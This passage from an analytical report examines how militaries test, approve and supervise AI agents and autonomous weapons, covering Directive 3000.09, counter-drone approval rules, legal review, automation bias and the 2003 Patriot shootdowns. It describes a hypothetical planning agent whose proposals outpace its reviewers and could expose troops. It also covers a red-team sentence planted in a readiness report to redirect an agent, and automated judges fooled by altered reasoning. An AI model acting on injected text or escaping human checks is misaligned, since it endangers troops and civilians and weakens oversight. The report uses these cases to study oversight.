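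| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small variations can grow |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memory can alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | An agent reorders its priorities, and a sensible adjustment can look just like a misreading of its orders |
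| Composability | Parts that work separately are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents pass one another text that no tester supplied |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Agents act quickly, change over time and delegate work |

In one of their five command scenarios, an agent tracks every unit in a theatre of war and proposes new assignments to the commander as units finish their tasks, suffer losses or arrive from elsewhere. It proposes two moves. The first sends a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The second removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

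A tester who sorts behaviour into classes may put two reassignments of units in the same class and test only one. If he tests the one involving the maintenance unit, the whole class passes. Listing every possibility soon becomes unmanageable. With 40 units and 15 possible new tasks, there are 600 ways to reassign one unit and about 175,000 ways to reassign two at once, even before he considers timing, which was the only thing that made the second proposal dangerous.

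Other assumptions may not hold in this scenario either. The agent decides which logistics feeds and reporting systems to query. If the tester simulates heavy losses to see how its proposals change, the agent may also consult different sources, and the tester then can't easily tell whether the losses or the new sources changed its advice. When more units come under the commander's authority, the agent starts to include them in its proposals, so the force it manages is no longer the one it was tested with. An officer must approve each move, but the agent sets the pace at which proposals reach him, and that affects how well he can check them.

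Tests of single agents would also miss any conflict between them, such as a convoy routed over a bridge that another agent wants destroyed.

Richard and colleagues relied mainly on reasoning and did not test any agent. They inferred the strain from the properties of agents and from published descriptions of the methods, most of which predate military use of agents. They saw only public documents, so classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps, and experienced testers may do things that are not in any manual. They found their interviewees through personal contacts. They also left out simpler machine learning, so their findings do not apply to a program that only labels drone video.

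These are good reasons not to read the study as evidence that agents misbehave in service. Its main point still holds, because it is about what anyone can infer from a test. The tester who sampled the maintenance unit has no evidence about the screening unit, and would have none even if the agent never made a bad proposal.

### Smaller claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command work". They think programmes could still defend several narrower claims if the methods behind them mature. Some of these claims would also help with simpler systems.

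One is that the system is fit for a particular job in stated conditions. Developers of self-driving cars already declare the roads, speeds and weather they designed the car for, then sample their tests from that range. The imagined gun might have approval only for daylight, over one base, against drones below a certain size. Testers could then use trial results to estimate how it will perform on missions, because both come from the same set of conditions. This works less well in war than on a motorway, because weather and road types change little from year to year, whereas an enemy will try to push the fighting outside the declared range. The claim also stops holding if a commander uses the gun somewhere else.

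Limits that operate while the system is running can do more against surprises, because they block an action without anyone having to predict what will lead to it. For an agent, a separate program can check each proposed action before it takes effect. In the scenario above, a rule might forbid any change to a screening unit within six hours of an attack unless the commander personally orders it. The rule would apply whether the agent had misread a report, picked up a bad habit or found a clever reason to move the unit. Similarly, a boundary in the navy drone's flight computer would have kept it out of foreign waters, even if entering them offered a better view of the ship's stern.

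Such a checker can be ordinary software with a few rules, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test the agent. But somebody has to think of each rule and state it precisely. "Do not move this unit before noon" is precise, but "Do not weaken the main attack" is closer to what the commander wants, and a program cannot check it without a good deal of military judgment. A limit on the drone's movements also would not have revealed that its software could track individual ships.

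Repeated runs are a more modest remedy. Testers give an agent the same task many times, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and measure how much the results vary. If it succeeds in 80 runs out of 100, its true success rate on that task is probably between about 72% and 88%. A single run would give almost no information about that rate. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy which found that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. A buyer who sees one impressive demonstration may be seeing only this variation. Even with repeated runs, an agent with a good average across tasks can be erratic on one of them, and repeating one scenario does not show how the agent will perform in the next.

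Testers also have to check how an agent reached its answer, because a plan may look fine even if the agent consulted a forbidden database or guessed at a missing figure. Reading every record of every run would take people far too long, so developers use other language models as judges. Richard and colleagues are rightly wary of these judges. In the first set of agent records that experts had marked for comparison, no automated judge did well on all types of task. Other researchers raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% by changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions. Such judges may help testers decide which records to read first, but a certificate should not rest on them.

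In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make the system fail. It is the most promising way to find behaviour that the designers missed, because the testers are not confined to the requirements. For example, they might plant a sentence in a readiness report telling the agent that a certain unit is free for other duties. The report would pass any check of its format, but an agent built on a language model may treat the sentence as an instruction. The best target is the complete system. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time produced unsafe output 43% of the time when an attacker combined them. The attacker was exploiting two separate models, so the figure does not predict how often a military staff system would fail, but it is a clear reason not to assume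 that a system is safe because its parts were approved.

A red team can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but a search that finds nothing proves much less, because the result depends on the team's skill, the time it had and the scenarios it tried. Red teaming also cannot measure how often a system fails, because the team picks cases to provoke failures. A sensible programme would use adversarial tests to discover what can go wrong, add limits against the worst failures, and then use random trials to estimate how often the others happen.

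### The cost of testing for longer

Soldiers may die while further trials delay a useful weapon. This is a serious argument, and it had a lot of influence in the Pentagon in the second half of 2026. According to a report that NDTV carried, the revised targeting doctrine states that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September applies similar thinking to counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials are to grant interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk, and to rely on test results that another service has already accepted. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled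 counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, so some details may differ.

Two days after the first memo, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. The office in charge will try a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would set up a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. The testers would understand the command's needs, but the organisation most eager to have a weapon would also judge whether it was ready.

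The case for speed is strongest for something like the imagined gun. Suppose that drone attacks on the base kill two people a month, that the gun would prevent half of those deaths, and that friendly helicopters pass the gun 100 times a month. After 300 clean trials, the testers still cannot exclude a failure rate of 1%, which would mean one helicopter shot at every month, perhaps with several people aboard. They would need another 2,700 clean passes to lower that limit to one helicopter every ten months. At 20 passes a day, this would take four and a half months, during which four or five people on the base would die whom the gun would have saved.

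The commander could also field the gun now and either keep helicopters out of its range or have a person confirm every shot while a helicopter is near. Either restriction would be somewhat inconvenient, but it would reduce the danger at once, and testing could continue in the meantime. Interim approval therefore makes good sense, but much less if nobody enforces the restrictions or finishes the trials.

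The objection also applies more strongly to repeating tests than to varying them. Going from 300 passes to 3,000 takes months and improves one estimate. A week of testing with fog, unfamiliar aircraft and a determined red team might reveal a fault that the extra 2,700 passes would miss. A force in a hurry should therefore cut repeated tests first. For the same reason, it should be careful about reusing results from other tests. The memo asks officials to reuse results for commanders who face the same threat, but recognising the same enemy drone over a desert and over a foggy harbour may be two quite different problems for the software.

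Early use can also produce evidence, in more realistic conditions than any test range offers. How much it produces depends on whether people can recognise a failure. When a gun wrongly fires at a helicopter, people on the base know within seconds. But if a planning agent moves the wrong unit and the attack goes badly, the staff may blame the weather, the enemy or the commander, and the agent's error will go unrecorded.

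## Who approves a system for use

After a weapon is tested, an official must decide whether it may enter service. For most American weapons, this decision is made within the ordinary procurement system. Directive 3000.09 adds a step called senior review for some autonomous weapons. Three of the Pentagon's highest officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before troops receive it. Whether senior review can catch an unforeseen ability depends on which weapons reach these officials and what they have to check.

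### Which weapons need senior review

The directive sorts weapons by how their users intend to employ them. The table applies the directive's rules to imagined systems, including the base-defence gun whose testers flew helicopters past it.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that fires at attacking drones by itself while a crew can stop it | No | Exempt as supervised local defence against equipment |
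| The same gun with nobody able to stop it | Yes | The exemption requires supervision |
| The same gun set to fire at people on foot | Yes | The exemption covers only "materiel" targets |
| Missile that homes in on a tank formation chosen by an operator | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Aircraft that hunts for any tank of one model | Yes | A type of target is not a specific group, so the weapon does the selecting |
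| Device that finds and jams enemy radars by itself | No | Exempt as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
| Program that breaks into enemy networks by itself | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| Unarmed drone that names ships | No | Not a weapon |

The exemption for supervised defences suits guns such as the Phalanx, but such weapons can still kill people, because a crewed aircraft also counts as materiel. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, although the batteries' crews could have held fire. In 2012 the Department of Defense limited the exemption to defending staffed bases and crewed vehicles, but the 2023 revision extended it to the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels.

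The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the word "intended". A weapon does not need senior review if its users do not intend it to choose its own targets in any mode. Tan points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. His example is the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

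Judging weapons by what they are intended to do spares officials from reviewing many ordinary weapons for uses that nobody plans. But the rule doesn't cover abilities that the designers don't know about. If they believed that a homing missile could not pick its own targets, the missile would not go to senior review, even if it later turned out to have that ability.

The 2012 version partly guarded against this by requiring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not pick new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 version drops that requirement. A drone that would choose its own targets after losing contact would presumably count as autonomous under the current definitions and need review, but this again depends on its makers knowing that it would behave this way.

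The directive does not cover cyber tools. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked why, Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, said that several other policies governed them and the department saw no need to add another. Those policies may be adequate, but the exclusion is awkward now that attacking networks is the best-measured skill that general-purpose models develop without being designed for it. Tan thinks it is unclear where agents that plan operations for a commander fall, and suggests that the updated directive should address them.

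### What the officials check

Suppose the Army wants a small armed aircraft to patrol a valley for an hour and attack any tank of a certain model. The Army must apply for senior review before formal development, which for a large programme begins at a procurement decision called Milestone B. At this stage, the proposal needs the signatures of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer.

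The officials are largely judging a plan. The Department of Defense requires them to verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, keeps each engagement within the intended time and area, and reduces the probability and consequences of failure. The design and the Army's intended use of the system must also account for risks to people and things that are not targets. For the patrol aircraft, that might mean asking what happens when a farmer drives a tractor past a tank. The officials also check that a testing plan exists and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

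Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research as an approving official, and the officials judge a finished weapon. They need test evidence that trained crews can understand and control it, a completed legal review, and an arrangement for monitoring it in service. Under the directive, using a prototype in real operations counts as fielding and needs approval, however the department bought it. A prototype used only in tests, exercises or experiments does not need this approval.

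Neither list requires the officials to ask what else the aircraft might be able to do. They could ask anyway, and testers must give them an analysis of emergent behaviour that might prompt them to. But most items on both lists are about whether the weapon does what its commanders and designers intend. The provisions for monitoring and rapid reprogramming are more useful against surprises, because they don't require anyone to have predicted the problem.

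An approval covers a later version of the aircraft unless changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved. Someone has to judge whether the changes go that far, and whether a weapon needs senior review in the first place. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for not making clear who decides. In practice much depends on the military service that wants the weapon, which must submit the application. Any finding that a weapon is exempt must be documented before development and again before fielding.

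A working group of officials, lawyers, testers and military staff can advise on whether a weapon needs review. Scharre considers this one of its main purposes, but under the directive the group gives such advice only on request, so a service that has no doubts about a weapon need not consult it. Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense (2023) were more positive. They thought the working group and a new flow chart had turned the vague 2012 process into one that officials could follow, without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons.

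### Waivers and the record of use

The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any reviewing official may request the waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent need, set an expiry date for the waiver or require a review afterwards, although Congress must now be notified.

In the 2012 version a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review, but the 2023 waiver clause has no such exception. This probably matters less than it seems, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver clause does not cover, still requires the services to have lawyers review every weapon they buy or modify. A waiver removes the duty of three senior officials to confirm that this review is complete.

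Very little is known about how often senior review takes place. Human Rights Watch quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service report as saying that no weapon was "known to have gone through" it, which leaves open whether any weapon had needed review. When asked in January 2023 whether there had been any reviews under the 2012 directive, a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons.

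Later evidence is indirect. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. In July, Tan found neither reports that the military had authorised an offensive weapon of this kind nor an official statement that it had not. In June, according to NDTV, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". If that is accurate, there may have been nothing to review except weapons still in development.

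The silence could mean that the military built few weapons that qualified, that it kept the reviews secret, or that programmes designed their weapons to fit an exemption. The last would not necessarily be a failure. If a company keeps an operator in charge of each attack to avoid two rounds of signatures, the rule has influenced the design without a review. But it would be a failure if the company merely described the product that way and crews approved every attack automatically.

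More systems will probably come up for approval. Army guidance issued in October 2026 calls for faster fielding of autonomous fires, meaning artillery and similar weapons, by the 2028 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners expect the defense secretary to delegate existing powers to it if Congress does not pass legislation for it. The 2023 directive would still require the same signatures for systems the command buys, even if it gains new powers.

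### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended on 3 September. No updated text appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear whether the department issued one or what it changed. The 2023 version remains the only available guide to the rules.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It replaces a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject and sets out four aims, which the White House calls adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay". Adaptation means fitting commercial or open-source products to military work. Assurance requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and tested. Accountability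 leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and for protecting civil liberties. The memorandum also sets terms for suppliers, including ending contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

Some of the memorandum's definitions are well suited to unexpected behaviour. Robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", and controllability means being able to monitor what a system does and correct it. The directive requires AI to be tested against its design requirements, and an update that turned these definitions into test requirements would fill part of the gap this leaves. The memorandum also called for standard test methods within 120 days, plans for an AI test range, and a separate policy on AI in national security systems generally, which could cover software that isn't a weapon.

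The demand for speed makes all this harder. The memorandum is meant to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Testers know least about newly released models, and a model can improve markedly within weeks, as Claude Mythos Preview did. The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive, which is a sensible response to changing technology, but a model could go through several versions between reviews.

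Critics disagree about how the memorandum affects oversight. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Washington privacy group EPIC, describes the memorandum's commitment to constitutional rights as lip service. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, observes that the memorandum places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This makes it clear who is in charge, but it helps less when the whole chain of command relies on the same mistaken description of a system, because an outsider would be more likely to question that description.

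### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

The clearest example of the new approach is Defense Secretary Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September. It applies to equipment that detects or brings down drones, especially around bases and critical infrastructure in the United States. The memo allows interim approvals and shared test results, and it also changes what happens when an official hesitates.

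Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. Each obstacle to approval must have an owner, a deadline and someone the requester can appeal to. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester informs the defense secretary's office. According to ExecutiveGov, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the body in charge of the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

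Under the corrected copy, dated 5 November, officials record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The correction otherwise seems to concern how paperwork is routed. It removes references to a deputy general counsel for uncrewed-systems programmes, including one that gave that lawyer a part in coordinating fielding reviews. Vincent reports that completed legal reviews now pass through the task force's legal adviser on their way to the department's general counsel. The Pentagon did not explain the change. The organisation responsible for removing delays therefore also handles the reviews that might cause them, although the general counsel still receives the results.

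The department says that the memo does not change the rules for operational use, authorise violations of law or permit compromises on safety (*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department's release as reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer). Nothing published suggests that the memo suspends senior review either.

Many counter-drone weapons, such as a supervised gun defending a base against a sudden drone attack, would be exempt from senior review. For these weapons, the ordinary safety and legal reviews that the memo speeds up may be the main checks before use. The memo also sets a looser test for reusing a safety review than the directive sets for reusing a senior approval. The directive lists a substantially different environment and new enemy countermeasures as grounds for another review. Under the memo, officials check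 whether the system, its configuration and its use are the same, and it is left to them to decide whether moving the gun from a desert to a foggy harbour is a material change.

### What the lawyers have to decide

The best-known basis for the legal review that the memo limits to ten days is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974.

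Reviewers first ask whether any treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban poison gas. They then ask whether it causes needless suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For a rifle, the answers depend mostly on the rifle itself, and the law leaves the choice of whom to shoot to the soldier and the commander. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that choice. If the imagined aircraft picks out tanks by itself, rather than relying on a pilot to do so, its reviewers have to know how well it distinguishes tanks from tractors.

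The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary on the protocol, explains that reviewers should judge a weapon by its normal or expected use at the time of the review. They don't have to imagine every possible misuse, because a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. This is reasonable for a rifle, since a soldier who shoots a prisoner has made his own choice. It works less well for the aircraft. If the aircraft unexpectedly learns to find tanks by following their fuel vehicles, and then attacks a civilian fuel lorry, nobody has misused it. It was carrying out its users' instructions, but by a method the reviewers had no reason to consider normal.

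Reviewers can deal with some of this uncertainty by attaching conditions to their approval. Suppose that the aircraft mistakes another vehicle for a tank in 1% of its attacks in open desert, but in 15% near villages. No law sets an acceptable error rate, so the lawyers have to use their judgment, and they might approve the aircraft for the desert but forbid its use near villages. They can compare the two settings only because testers measured both rates. If the trials took place only in the desert, nobody would know the error rate near villages, and a careful reviewer would limit the approval to the desert.

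Unpredictability makes broad approval of a weapon hard to justify, though it does not make the weapon unlawful in itself. It is also unclear when a software update turns an approved weapon into a new one. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. A narrow reading would exclude tools that greatly influence who is killed, while a very broad one would require legal review of every military map program.

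Only a small minority of the protocol's members have publicly described a standing review procedure. They include Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Most of these states rarely publish the results, so outsiders may know that a review exists but not how demanding it is.

### Britain, China and Israel

The British system covers more kinds of software than Directive 3000.09, but its threshold is less definite. The Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known as JSP 936, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry's work, not only in weapons, and covers a system's whole life. Each major defence organisation must have a senior officer responsible for the proper use of AI. The imagined ship-recognition software would therefore come under JSP 936 from the start, whereas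 the American directive would not apply until the software became part of a weapon.

Unlike the United States, Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee urged it to adopt one in 2023, but the government declined. The government says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. Without a definition, it is hard to check these statements or decide which weapons should receive extra scrutiny. Critics can at least identify the gaps in the American definitions.

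China belongs to the protocol, so it must review new weapons. It has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and outsiders cannot tell who approves a Chinese autonomous weapon or on what evidence. It has published diplomatic papers, including one for United Nations talks on these weapons in 2018. That paper listed five features of the systems China wanted to discuss. They included lethality, a complete lack of human control, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once started, and "evolution", meaning that the machine learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

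That is an unusually direct official description of an unanticipated capability. But many analysts read the list as requiring a weapon to have all five features, and on that reading it offers little protection. An armed drone that learned new tactics on its own would fall outside the category if it had an off switch.

Israel has not joined the protocol, though it has said that its military lawyers review new weapons. The most detailed account of how it approved an AI system is Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, which said the army used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army gave general permission to use Lavender's lists after staff manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found the program about 90% accurate. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described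 the tool as a database that helps analysts compare sources, and said that analysts examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, the approval rested on a single average. At 90% accuracy, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people wrongly marked, and the average would not show whether they had something in common, such as a relative's name or a second-hand phone. The American rules would not necessarily have required more senior approval, because Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review of a program that suggests targets while an officer approves each strike.

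### How much delay is review worth?

Those who want faster approval are right that some of the waiting has little to do with safety. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes long delays over radio frequencies and permission to connect equipment to military networks. Waiting for a frequency keeps a counter-drone gun out of use without revealing anything about how its software behaves. The memo also orders the services to share hazard assessments, which could improve reviews. If no weapon went through senior review before 2019, the review itself is unlikely to have been a major cause of delay, although the prospect of it may have discouraged some proposals.

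The case for shortening safety and legal reviews is weaker, because these reviews can produce information that commanders need. Ten days may be plenty for a lawyer to review a familiar radio jammer. Whether it is enough for a gun whose software has learned to recognise targets depends on what the lawyer can demand before the ten days begin. If "necessary information" includes test results for the place where troops will use the gun, the deadline is reasonable. If it means only the manufacturer's specification, the lawyer will quickly approve the gun without test evidence of how it performs there.

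The department may also lack the staff to review AI quickly and well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report published in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anybody would monitor their system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February.

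Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But the staffing figure does not depend on the survey. An office of three can meet its deadlines by reviewing systems less closely, and nobody would notice until a system did something that a more careful review might have caught.

The memo's rules on refusals add to that pressure. An official who refuses approval has to sign an explanation and send it to a task force whose job is to speed things up. The department's summary of the memo mentions no similar duty to explain an approval. An official who is unsure how a gun performs in fog will find it easier to approve the gun than to refuse it, even though that uncertainty is a good reason for another week of trials. An interim approval would suit that official better than full approval or refusal. It could cover clear weather for 60 days and lapse unless trials in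 fog go well.

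## Commanders and operators as a check during operations

Commanders decide where and when to use a system, and operators watch it work, so they are responsible for keeping its use within the limits of its approval. If a gun is approved only for clear weather, for example, they have to stop using it when fog comes in. They can also prevent harm that testers and officials did not foresee, but only if they recognise it in time. Experiments and wartime experience suggest that people often fail to do so when a machine is usually right.

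### How authority to use force passes down

In the United States, authority over military operations runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the head of a combatant command, a headquarters responsible for one region or one kind of task. Commanders at each level delegate part of their authority to subordinates, down to a ship, a squadron or a missile battery. Each order sets a mission and usually limits the area, the time and the kinds of target. Rules of engagement govern when troops may fire. A commander can generally tighten these rules but needs permission to loosen them, and he stays responsible for whatever he delegates.

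A regional commander might allow a brigade to strike radar sites in one province but reserve for himself the decision on any strike likely to harm civilians. The brigade commander might let a captain choose the weapon and the moment. Software that proposes a strike has none of this delegated authority. An officer with the authority to approve the strike must do so before it goes ahead, and the software shouldn't be able to do anything that the officer could not order.

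Self-defence is the main exception, because a unit that believes it is under attack can usually fire without asking permission. Crews of defensive weapons therefore often have wide freedom to fire and very little time to decide whether they should.

The power to stop a system is divided among people in the same chain. The operator who watches a weapon all day may control only one console, while the regional commander who can suspend it throughout the region rarely sees it working.

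### What an operator needs in order to stop a system

To supervise a system effectively, an operator needs an accurate understanding of it, the authority to intervene, enough time, and a workload one person can manage. Richard and colleagues draw these conditions from decades of research on how people work with machines. They list effective supervision as one of eight testing assumptions that AI agents weaken.

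An accurate picture means knowing what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where it stops being reliable. The screen may not show this. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a map of ships for a naval task group that each officer inherits when coming on watch. The map mixes what sensors detected with what the agent inferred on earlier watches, and the officer cannot tell them apart, so she may treat a guess from the previous night as a sighting.

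Operators need the authority to halt a system without first asking permission when there is no time to ask. A sergeant who must telephone headquarters before halting a gun can't stop it in time if it fires within ten seconds. She also needs to know that her superiors won't punish her for an honest mistake, since a needless halt during a drone attack could get people killed too. And the halt has to work, which depends on the engineers.

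Time and workload limit how many recommendations officers can check. Suppose a system sends a headquarters 240 recommendations an hour, split evenly among four officers. Each officer has one minute per recommendation. If a proper check takes five minutes, the four officers can check only 48 an hour, a fifth of the total. Checking all 240 would take 20 officers.

The headquarters could slow the system down, find more officers, or have the four check only the riskiest recommendations. The last option requires neither a slower system nor more staff, and it works well for known risks such as targets near hospitals. It works badly for behaviour that nobody foresaw, because the staff would have no reason to classify those recommendations as risky. If 5% of all recommendations are wrong, 12 wrong ones arrive every hour. Officers who checked 48 at random each hour and never made a mistake would find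 two or three of them on average.

Because the system sets the pace, the officers' workload also grows during heavy fighting. More is happening, so the system makes more proposals and the officers have less time to review each one. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

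### What experiments show about people who supervise machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 by giving 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a reliable but imperfect computer aid that told them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two thirds of the time.

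Professional experience does not remove the problem. In a 1998 simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found that airline pilots made both kinds of error. Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

A little knowledge of AI may even increase overreliance on it. In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research institute, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short course that teaches officers what a system can do, but not how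 it fails, could therefore make them trust it too much.

People who only watch a machine also become less aware of what is happening. They notice failures later and need time to work out the situation before they can act. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and tended to lower workload, but left people less aware and less able to cope when the machine failed. The harm was most likely once the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. Project Maven has moved in that direction, from labelling objects in drone video to offering options for a strike.

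None of these percentages applies directly to a military headquarters. The students had little at stake, and their aid was much simpler than a modern targeting system. Officers who know that a mistake could kill a family may check more carefully, although fatigue and enemy fire would tend to make them less careful. But the studies do show that people monitoring a machine can miss its errors even when the evidence needed to catch them is in plain view.

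### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, its computers classify them, and the crew sees the results as icons on a screen and can hold fire.

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the second jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed it was heading for them. The battery sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, although it seemed normal to the two airmen on board. The Patriot crew fired under its self-defence rules and killed both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

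The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, records that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system but had taught them little about spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

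Many accounts mention that the battery was in "autonomous" mode. FlightGlobal (2004) connects the term with the state of the battery's communications, so it seems to mean that the battery was working without its normal link to other units. It was still the crew who decided to fire. With a better link, another unit might have recognised the Tornado.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Less is known about this case. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Scharre writes that the operators believed a ballistic missile was approaching and that an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was set to fire automatically, so the missiles launched without a separate order. On this account, the officer meant only to prepare for a possible launch and did not know the order would cause one.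 The AI Incident Database, however, describes the launch as following approval to fire.

Investigators disagreed about the causes. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty equipment and found that the crew had followed procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists eight contributing factors that the British board identified, including broad criteria for classifying a missile, the rules of engagement, crew training and the routing of aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported.

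An Army briefing gave one reason the operators were a weak check. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot control officers mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Others had foreseen the problem behind the shootdowns, but a crew with a minute to act had not. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* recounts that the Defense Science Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

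The same board called the Patriot a "substantial success", and Fox News reported that the batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles. Both judgments can be true because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights and 10 enemy missiles pass a battery, and the computer recognises every missile but mistakes one in 1,000 friendly flights for a missile. Ten of the crew's 20 alarms would be friendly aircraft, even though the computer was right about 99.9% of friendly flights. A crew trained to trust the computer would have no way of knowing this.

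### Twenty seconds for a name

The Israeli army reportedly used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The concern in this case is the reviewing officers' workload more than their reaction time, because they were not under attack and could have taken longer over each name.

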